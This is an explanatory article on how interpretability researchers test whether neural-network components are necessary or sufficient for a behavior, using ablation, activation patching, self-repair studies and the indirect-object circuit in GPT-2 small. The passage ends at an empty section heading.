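# Sufficiency and necessity as tests of features and circuits in neural networks

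## What does it mean for part of a network to be sufficient or necessary for a behavior?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained neural network does by the computations inside it. Researchers in the field use necessity and sufficiency tests to find out what a part of a network does. A part is necessary for a behavior if disabling it breaks the behavior. It is sufficient if supplying its activity, or leaving it as the only part at work, makes the behavior appear. A part can meet one condition without meeting the other. A car's battery is necessary for starting the car but not sufficient, because other parts are needed too. In a house with two staircases, either one is sufficient for getting upstairs, so neither is necessary.

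### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from these vectors and adds it to them, so at any depth a token's vector is the original plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

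A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head gives each earlier position a weight (it "attends" to some positions more than others), reads from the positions with high weight, and writes the result at the current position. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately and transforms what is already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ is

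$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $\text{Attn}_\ell$ is the summed output of the layer's heads and $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after they have written to it. At the end the network turns the final sum into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

The addition makes the tests practical because a researcher can change one term of the sum without changing the other terms in that layer. Later layers then recompute their outputs from the altered sum.

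An activation is the number or vector that a component produces on a particular input. Activations differ from prompt to prompt, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. All the tests below change only activations.

Researchers agree less on what "feature" means. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the basic units of a network's representations, which cannot be split into simpler independent factors. One neuron may respond both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars, so researchers often look for features among directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature for a concept as a structure in activation space that predicts the concept's presence and is causally relevant to it. Identifying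 a feature under this definition requires intervening on the network, but the definition doesn't specify whether "causally relevant" means necessary, sufficient or both.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that someone proposes as what carries out a given behavior.

### A running example: Mary and John

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The circuit performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

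The usual measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The mean probability of the right name was 49%, since other words can also follow "gave a drink to".

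The logit difference is useful because it isolates the choice between the two names. A component that raises both names' logits equally, perhaps because it detects that some name should come next, leaves the difference unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the alternatives but warn that an intervention that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement. They therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

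The proposed circuit has 26 attention heads. Its name mover heads attend from the last position to the earlier names and copy the name they attend to into the prediction. Its duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and its S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this to turn the name movers' attention away from "John".

### What ablation puts in a component's place

Ablating a head means overwriting its output with something uninformative. There are three common choices of what to write.

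Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is the simplest method but also the crudest, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. If an attention head's output varies around a nonzero average, later layers may rely on that average as a constant, and zeroing the head removes both the constant and the information the head carries. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

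Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes information that varies across those inputs and keeps information they share. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same sentence structure but three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. The output of a head ablated this way still indicates that a name belongs in the blank, but not which name. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have removed too little, because they all repeat a name and the average would have kept that information.

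Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input, such as the same sentence with different names. Like mean ablation, this keeps the network's activations closer to their usual values.

The choice of replacement value does not always change the conclusion. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran their main experiments on five language models using zeros as the replacement values, then repeated them using means and reached the same conclusions. In other experiments, the choice reverses the conclusion, as a later example shows.

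### Activation patching, step by step

Ablation takes information out. Activation patching can put it in. The method needs a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, made their IOI pairs by changing the second mention of the subject. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", with the answer "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the drink, and the answer becomes "John". To test a single attention head:

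1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save the head's output. This is the source run.
2. Run the network on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, still counted as "Mary" minus "John". It should now be negative.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, and when the computation reaches the chosen head, overwrite its output with the saved one. This is the destination run. All later layers recompute as usual.
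4. Measure the logit difference again and see how far it has moved.

Zhang and Nanda express the movement as a fraction:

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Zero means the patch did nothing, and one means it fully restored the clean behavior. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted one and −2.1 after the patch. The effect is 1.4 divided by 7, or 0.2, so patching this one head closes a fifth of the gap between the corrupted and clean results. Repeating the procedure for all 144 heads shows which ones carry the relevant information.

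Denoising means patching clean activations into a corrupted run. Noising, also called resample ablation, means patching corrupted activations into a clean run to see whether the behavior breaks down. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests which components are sufficient to restore a behavior, and noising tests which are necessary to maintain it. The two methods can identify quite different sets of components.

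Patching can only detect parts that handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a prompt about which country Angela Merkel leads, paired with the same prompt about Joe Biden. Patching between them can find the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It will miss components that register "this is a political leader" or "the answer is a country", even if they are essential to the answer, because their activations are the same in both runs and overwriting them changes nothing.

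### Four tests

Removing and inserting, applied to single parts or to whole sets, give the four tests on which most claims about features and circuits rest.

| Test | What the researcher does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one part | Runs the clean prompt and replaces that part's activation | Is the part necessary to maintain the behavior? |
| Patch one part in | Runs the corrupted prompt and inserts the part's clean activation | Is the part sufficient to restore the behavior? |
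| Keep only a set | Runs the clean prompt and ablates everything outside the set | Is the set sufficient in isolation? |
| Remove a whole set | Runs the clean prompt and ablates every member of the set together | Is the set as a whole necessary, or can the rest of the network manage without it? |

Ablating parts one at a time does not show the effect of ablating them all together. Some attention heads have backups that take over when the usual head fails, so a part can look unnecessary on its own and still belong to a group that is necessary.

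Keeping only a set of parts causes the most confusion, because it tests sufficiency even though the researcher does it entirely by ablation. The researcher ablates everything outside the set, whereas a necessity test ablates the set itself. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on protein sequences, describes zeroing everything except a hypothesized circuit as the inverse of the necessity test. If the behavior survives, the circuit can produce it without the other parts, but this doesn't show that the network would fail without the circuit.

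Tests on the same circuits can give very different results depending on whether the researcher ablates the circuit or the rest of the model. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both tests in four models, for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. Circuits that could reproduce the behavior on their own were often large. But removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections from the intact model pushed its faithfulness score, which measures agreement with the normal model, below 0.1 in all four. This small group of connections was necessary, but the behavior also needed many others.

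*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) sorts the tests by whether they destroy or restore the clean signal, and whether they do so inside or outside the proposed circuit. In one test that the table above omits, a researcher runs the corrupted prompt, restores clean activations everywhere except in the circuit, and checks whether the behavior stays absent. If it returns, the circuit is not the only route to the answer.

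### Two meanings of "sufficient"

Being sufficient to restore a behavior is different from being sufficient in isolation, but papers use "sufficient" for both, and Barez and colleagues do so within a single survey. Their sufficiency score replaces everything outside the chosen components, which tests sufficiency in isolation. Their appendix states the condition for a component S as "only S is active", but tests it by patching S's clean activation into a corrupted run. The whole network is active in that run, and every later layer can use what the patch supplies.

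The name mover heads, for example, should pass the restoration test but fail the isolation test. Suppose a researcher saves their outputs from the clean run and patches them into the corrupted one. The saved outputs already favor "Mary" because the duplicate token heads and S-inhibition heads acted before the name movers in the clean run. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a patched component has already received clean input from every layer below it, so the patch can restore the behavior without restoring those layers. Now suppose the researcher keeps only the name movers and mean-ablates all the other heads. The name movers still attend to names and copy them, but nothing steers them away from "John". On Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit, they should lose most of their preference for "Mary".

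Conversely, a part may belong to a circuit that runs well in isolation but restore very little when patched in alone. Zhang and Nanda patched each head of GPT-2 small on IOI pairs and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With the name-swapped prompts, they detected neither of the two duplicate token heads, although both are in the circuit.

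The isolation test gives stronger evidence that a circuit can produce the behavior by itself. Miller and colleagues point out that when a researcher restores a circuit inside a corrupted run, the clean signal can leak into connections outside the circuit. Ablating all of those connections prevents this, but it damages the network much more and requires the researcher to define what counts as outside the circuit.

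That second difficulty is a practical reason to prefer restoration. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects ("the key to the cabinet is", "the keys to the cabinet are"). They tested necessity by mean ablation. For sufficiency, they swapped a component's activations between the singular and plural sentences and measured the resulting shift in verb preference as a fraction of the shift from changing the subject itself. This is the same fraction as the patching effect above. They chose this test over ablating the rest of the network because "the rest" is hard to define, especially for a single component. The choice seems right for single neurons, but "sufficient" then means sufficient to restore the preference, so a high score doesn't show that the component can do the job alone.

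### What a verdict depends on

Whether a component is necessary or sufficient depends on the task, the set of inputs, the replacement value and the threshold.

A part that is necessary for one behavior may be necessary for every other behavior too. Li and Subramani found circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks, including IOI and addition, then ablated each circuit and tested the model on all six tasks. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. They also compared each circuit with a random group of components of the same size and makeup, because ablating almost any large group does some harm. Without such a comparison, a drop in performance is weak evidence that the parts matter for that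 task in particular.

A circuit's measured sufficiency can vary between inputs, even within one task. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit, running alone, kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues tested it again, the figure was consistently higher for prompts with the names in one order than in the other, and it varied widely from prompt to prompt. A circuit can average 87% and still do badly on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues also varied how they did the ablation, such as whether they replaced whole heads or only the connections between them, and some versions gave scores above 100% or below zero.

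The clearest example of how the replacement value can change the result is a tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues examined. Its weights came from a compiler rather than training, so its algorithm is known. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter "x". One of its connections carries information that the model uses only to work out the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation replaces that information with an identical copy, the output does not change, and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, and the connection looks necessary. Both results are correct, because whether the connection is necessary depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. The researcher has to decide that before the test can show whether the connection is necessary.

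Sufficiency and necessity can be measured by degree, so a yes-or-no answer requires a threshold. Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that scored at least 50% on both; a 90% threshold would have given a group at least as large. Barez and colleagues concede that such cutoffs may have no theoretical grounding. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to weigh performance against size, and consider 80% of the performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%. That preference is reasonable for someone who wants a compact explanation, but someone who needs to predict the model's failures could reasonably choose the larger set.

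## Why can ablation miss a component that does the work?

An ablation score measures what the network loses after the later layers have recomputed their outputs, which can be much less than the ablated component was contributing. Other components may already do the same job, or their outputs may change to compensate once the component is gone. The component then looks unnecessary, even though it contributed to the output in the normal run.

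A component's direct effect is how much its own output raises the right answer's logit when every other component's output stays fixed. Ablation measures the total effect, which is how much that logit changes when a researcher ablates the component and lets the later layers respond. The total effect is often smaller than the direct effect, which is surprising because losing an important component should also deprive later ones of their input.

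### The name mover knockout

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads of the IOI circuit at once to check that they had not missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

To find out which heads had taken over, Wang and colleagues left the name movers ablated and repeated the search that had first identified them. The search uses path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, here the routes to the logits that bypass all other attention heads. They took the eight heads with the largest direct influence on the logit difference and called them backup name movers.

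Before the knockout, four of these eight heads closely resembled name movers, and two attended equally to both names and copied both. The other two copied the wrong answer, "John". One of them paid more attention to the first "John" and copied that, and the other seemed to track the subjects of clauses and copied the second "John".

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which trains the network to work even when parts are missing.

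### The Hydra effect

Dropout cannot be the whole explanation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. For each prompt, they resample-ablated one layer at a time, replacing its activations with ones from 15 other prompts, and measured every layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after the ablation.

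When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its direct effect. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer's logit down (they call this erasure), also pushed it down less after the ablation. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

That experiment removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on general text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They defined self-repair as the part of the lost direct effect that does not show up in the output:

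$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the self-repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clean mechanism. Their measure counts only changes that follow the ablation, so it misses one common reason for low ablation scores.

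### Parallel copies

If two parts always do the same job and either is enough, as in an OR gate, ablating one of them leaves the output unchanged, even if the other part does not change its behavior in response.

Ablating a component can have little effect even when no other component duplicates it. Suppose two components each add 1 to a score, and the network gives a certain answer whenever the score is positive. Ablating either one leaves the score at 1 and the answer unchanged, although each contributed half of the original score. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that a network can have this structure without any repair mechanism, and that patching any one of the components can still flip the answer.

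*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines heads in models that process both images and text. These heads favor an answer from prior knowledge when it conflicts with the picture. Qwen-VL 7B has 21 of them. Of the answers that flipped when the researchers ablated the whole group, 85.5% did not flip when they ablated any one head alone. But single ablations still cut the prior answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. A researcher would therefore have missed most of these heads by counting flipped answers instead of measuring logits. The group's effect was more concentrated in PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for 60.3% of it.

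True duplicates are harder to detect, because ablating one of them may not change even the logits. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to sort numbers and ablated a set of mostly early components that had looked unimportant. Removing them one at a time reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing them together reduced it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that ratio divides it by the average single loss. Dividing by the sum of the single losses would be fairer and would give a smaller ratio. In one of the ten training runs, single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, while the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero. These results establish redundancy, but they don't show whether the components were all active beforehand or compensated for one another only after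 ablation.

### Backups that respond to damage

Researchers can tell a backup from a parallel copy by ablating a part while freezing the suspected backups, which means holding their outputs at the values from the normal run. Freezing stops a backup from compensating for the ablated part, but it has no effect on a parallel copy because the copy's output would not have changed anyway.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how backup heads compensate for ablated name movers in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backup heads lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response was maintaining part of the behavior. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as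 much damage as the sum of ablating each separately.

A backup of this kind can escape any score computed on the undamaged model. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect as an irrelevant part. Their remedy is to ablate each candidate $u$ twice, once in the normal model and once after removing a known set $S$, and to score how much its effect grows:

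$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far ablating $u$ shifts the model's output. With the name movers as $S$, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 50% for chance. The comparison is biased toward the new method, because Wang and colleagues had picked the eight backups by their effect after the same knockout. But when $S$ was a different set of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the new method's score fell to about 40%, so the high score depended on removing the name movers in particular.

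The evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues used the same score to choose missing heads to add to circuits for copying repeated text in eight more models. The chosen heads did better than random heads in all eight models, but in only five did they do better than the next heads in the model's own ranking for that kind of copying, which is a simpler way to choose.

### Opposition that disappears

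Some apparent repair happens because a component that opposed the ablated part becomes less active. Besides the name movers, Wang and colleagues had found two negative heads that lower the correct name's logit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained how one of them works. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love". If a researcher ablates the name movers, "Mary" is no longer strongly predicted, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in IOI to these two heads. The backup heads work by a different mechanism.

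Rushing and Nanda found the same pattern in individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer compensated for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral (0) to that of the opposite verdict (−1), and measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the right answer. A backup that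 switches on after damage should stay flat at first and then rise. Instead the contributions followed roughly straight lines:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. For 52 of those the slope was negative, so the unit contributed more as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads of the IOI circuit, and seven fitted the law, all with negative slopes. They conclude that ablation releases opposition that was already present.

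The straight lines are good evidence against a switch, at least for this task and for units that Ahmad and colleagues selected because their outputs relate to truth or falsehood. But a negative slope doesn't mean that a head opposed the right answer in the normal run. As a group, the IOI backups already favored "Mary" before the knockout and did so more strongly afterwards, so "dormant" is too strong a word for them. Gong and colleagues also saw the backups' response grow as they removed more of the name movers. The two papers therefore disagree less than their wording suggests, since both describe heads that contribute more as the name movers contribute less.

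*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that layers oppose each other in undamaged networks. It compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, adjusting the correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't account for the IOI result.

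### Rescaling what remains

The last way to lose part of an ablation's effect involves no attention head or neuron. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length as a vector. This step is called LayerNorm, or RMSNorm in a simpler version. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no later component reacts, Rushing and Nanda show that

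$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, the correct answer might have a logit of 15, with one head contributing 0.5 of it. If ablating that head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 to the logit and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, so rescaling has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

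Rushing and Nanda estimated that LayerNorm's rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they offer this figure only as a rough indication. For a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no later attention or MLP layer could compensate, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct answer's logit even though the head had been supporting that answer. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed.

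Rescaling matters less when the measure is a logit difference, because it multiplies the difference by a constant factor. A factor of 1.02 adds only 0.07 to a difference of 3.5. Rescaling also does not explain most of the backup heads' growth in importance in the IOI circuit. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors fixed, the heads kept about 80% of that growth. Ahmad and colleagues put the share of rescaling in their own experiments at 4.5% or less.

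### How much of this ablation can survive

The main defense of ablation is that repair is usually partial. McGrath and colleagues found that repair fell short of the lost effect at every layer past the thirteenth, so ablating those layers still showed some effect. Rushing and Nanda add that someone looking for a circuit only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components matter far more than the rest, and they will still stand out even if repair hides half of their effect.

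This defense works for typical heads on general text. It is weaker for narrow tasks, where Rushing and Nanda accept that repair can be complete. In IOI, repair was nearly complete, leaving a 5% drop. Repair also differs between components, so it can change how those near the cutoff rank.

Ablating components in groups can reveal contributions that single ablations miss. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested how well GPT-2 small copies a repeated sequence of random tokens. Ablating the five heads known for this kind of copying removed 60.8% of the ability. Ablating a group of 30 heads that included those five removed 94.7%, while ablating random groups of the same size typically removed about 2%. The extra loss can't come from heads that only supply the five with input, because the five were already ablated, so other heads must have been copying by another route.

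Choosing which heads to ablate together is difficult because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form about 10,000 pairs and nearly half a million triples. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from a known set. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead estimates each head's contribution while ablating 75% of the heads at once, which leaves few others to compensate. Ablating more than half of the heads gave better rankings than ablating fewer, meaning that fewer top-ranked heads were needed to reproduce the model's behavior equally well.

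If ablating a part causes a much larger drop than ablating random groups of the same size, the network could not maintain the behavior without that part, even with whatever repair was available. A small drop shows that the network could maintain the behavior without the part under that replacement value. The low score for the name movers correctly reflects that GPT-2 small doesn't need them to answer "Mary", but it doesn't show that they contributed little in the normal run. To measure that contribution, researchers have to look at the name movers' direct effect or freeze the later components during the ablation.

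## When do patching a component in and patching it out disagree?

Denoising patches a component's clean activation into a corrupted run, and noising does the reverse. The two often disagree, even though they use the same component and the same pair of prompts. One reason is self-repair, in which other components compensate for the patched one. They can also disagree without self-repair, because the rest of the network starts out corrupted in denoising and clean in noising.

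### AND and OR

Heimersheim and Nanda show the difference with three components, A, B and C. A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. Suppose A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. C might combine them with AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, or with OR, which gives 1 if at least one is.

| Run | A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
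| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with B noised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with B denoised | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With AND, noising either input breaks the behavior, so a researcher who noises one component at a time finds both A and B. Denoising either input does nothing, because the other is still 0. With OR, denoising either input restores the behavior, and noising either one does nothing, because the other is still 1. With either gate, noising C breaks the behavior and denoising C restores it.

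Denoising A and noising B both leave A at 1 and B at 0, so the output is the same and only the baseline differs. If C is an AND gate, it outputs 0, which is a drop from the clean run but no change from the corrupted run.

In real transformers, Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND gates where one component depends on another, such as a later attention head that needs an earlier head's output. They expect OR gates where components work in parallel, as backup heads do. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third type, the ADDER gate, where C is the sum of its inputs. They prove that noising recovers all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates and that denoising recovers all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates. Some circuit searches combine noising and denoising for this reason.

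Whether a gate counts as AND or OR depends on which behavior the researcher is studying. An AND gate outputs 0 whenever either input is 0, so it acts as an OR gate when the behavior of interest is the output 0. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" therefore swaps the results of denoising and noising. The labels AND and OR describe how components jointly produce one behavior on one pair of prompts, and they can change when the prompts do.

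### From "Nobel Peace" to "Prize"

Heimersheim and Nanda also invent a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". Nothing else in the network matters. The corrupted prompts are random English words.

Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the vectors of both input words are all necessary. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron. The neuron acts as an AND gate on the head's output and the word "Peace". Restoring the head's output puts "Nobel" back, but the second word is still random, so the neuron receives only one of the two required inputs. Restoring the neuron's own output works because the neuron computed it in the clean run, where both inputs were present.

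Patching single connections (path patching) gives more detail. To restore "Prize", a researcher has to denoise the connection from "Nobel" to the head and the one from "Peace" to the neuron. To keep "Prize" in a clean run while noising everything else, the researcher has to leave those two connections clean and also a third, from the head to the neuron.

The two denoised connections form what Heimersheim and Nanda call a cross-section of the circuit, meaning that every route from the prompt to "Prize" passes through one of them. Once both are clean, the later steps recompute correctly without further patching. The neuron's output is another cross-section, and it needs only one patch. Noising, by contrast, finds every stage of the circuit, because damage at any stage carries forward to the output.

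A successful denoising patch may be weak evidence of where the network computes the answer. For example, restoring the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer brings back the clean answer in any network and on any task, because the prediction depends on nothing else. Denoising is more informative when the patched component is small or comes early.

The result for the head also depends on the corrupted prompt. If the researcher replaces only "Nobel" and leaves "Peace" in place, the neuron already has half of its input, so denoising the head alone now restores "Prize". If the researcher replaces only "Peace", the head is already copying "Nobel", so denoising it changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such narrow changes when looking for a circuit, because they make denoising more sensitive and noising less so. The drawback is that a component can count as sufficient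 only because the corrupted prompt left the components it works with intact.

### Contrast and level

Logic gates have only two values, whereas the components of a transformer add vectors of any size to the residual stream. Khemais works out what patching and ablation do when these contributions simply add up. Suppose the network chooses between two answers according to the sign of a score:

$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x)$$

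Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly component $i$ writes to the stream on input $x$, and $\beta_i$ is the weight of that writing in the score. Khemais calls these components carriers. The term $s_0(x)$ covers everything else, including any constant bias.

Take two inputs, $x_A$ with a positive score and $x_B$ with a negative one (they have nothing to do with the components A and B above). Patching carrier $i$ from $x_A$ into a run on $x_B$ changes the score by

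$$\beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)]$$

which is the carrier's contrast between the two inputs. Setting the carrier to zero on $x_B$ changes the score by

$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

which depends only on the carrier's level on that one input. Neither quantity limits the other. A carrier with the value 5 on both inputs has no contrast, so patching it does nothing, while zeroing it may do great damage. A carrier with the value 5 on $x_A$ and 0 on $x_B$ has a large contrast, but zeroing it on $x_B$ does nothing.

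Khemais uses this difference to build a case in which every carrier is sufficient by patching and none is necessary by ablation. The smallest version has two carriers with weight 1, each with the value 1 on $x_A$ and −1/2 on $x_B$. Nothing else affects the score, so it is 2 on $x_A$ and −1 on $x_B$.

| What happens to one of the two carriers | Score on $x_A$ | Score on $x_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | −1 |
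| It takes its value from the other input | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| It becomes zero | 1 | −1/2 |

Patching one carrier into $x_B$ raises the score from −1 to 1/2 and flips the decision. Zeroing one carrier on $x_B$ raises the score only to −1/2, so the decision stays the same.

This comparison mixes two behaviors. The patch tests whether a carrier is sufficient to produce the positive answer, while the ablation on $x_B$ tests whether the negative answer depends on that carrier. Testing necessity for the positive answer requires starting from $x_A$. Noising one carrier there lowers the score from 2 to 1/2, and zeroing it lowers the score to 1, so the answer stays positive in both cases. Each carrier is therefore sufficient to restore the positive answer but not necessary to maintain it, as in an OR gate. Noising both carriers lowers the score to −1 and flips the decision.

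Denoising or noising one carrier still shifts the score by 1.5, half of the gap between 2 and −1. The verdicts differ only because the score starts two units from zero on $x_A$ and one unit from zero on $x_B$. Suppose a bias of −1 lowers both scores, to 1 and −2. Denoising or noising one carrier then gives −1/2, so noising flips the decision and denoising does not. The same carriers with the same contrasts now behave like an AND gate.

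When components' contributions add, patching one in and patching it out agree in their effect on the score but may disagree in how many answers they flip. This is another reason to report logit differences alongside accuracy.

### How far the additive model applies

Khemais assumes that each component writes along a fixed direction, that removing one component leaves all the others unchanged, and that the score is a linear function of the residual stream. Self-repair breaks the second assumption. So does the ordinary layout of a transformer layer, because the MLP reads the stream after the attention heads have written to it. If $r$ is the stream at that point, $\eta$ the part that an ablated head had written, and $g$ the MLP together with the rescaling step before it, the MLP's output changes by

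$$\Delta = g(r - \eta) - g(r)$$

The additive model leaves this term out. When only the MLP is ablated, no such term arises within the layer.

Khemais tested the model on small transformers with three or four layers. In the main task, the network sees pairs of keys and values, followed by a marker and one more token. The marker indicates whether that token is the key to look up or a substitute that the network must first translate back into the key. In one trained network, patching the output of the first MLP from a prompt with a plain key into a prompt with a substitute restored a median of 104% of the difference and flipped the answer 85% of the time. Yet when Khemais edited the weights to remove the same signal, the network still answered 57% of the substitute prompts correctly.

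This MLP is a real example of a component that looks much more important under patching than under ablation, but it is weaker evidence than the theorem. The patch tested whether the MLP could make the network read the token literally, and the ablation tested whether the network could still translate it, so the two figures measure different behaviors. The ablation also caused errors on 43% of prompts, a large effect for a supposedly dispensable component.

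Across 39 ablations in five networks, the additive model predicted the ablated network's answers less well as the interaction it omitted grew (rank correlation −0.83). An apparent cutoff in the first 14 ablations, above which the model failed, did not hold in the full set, and Khemais withdrew it. The assumption of a linear score held exactly because the networks for this task, unlike ordinary language models, had no rescaling step before the output.

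### When contributions do not add up

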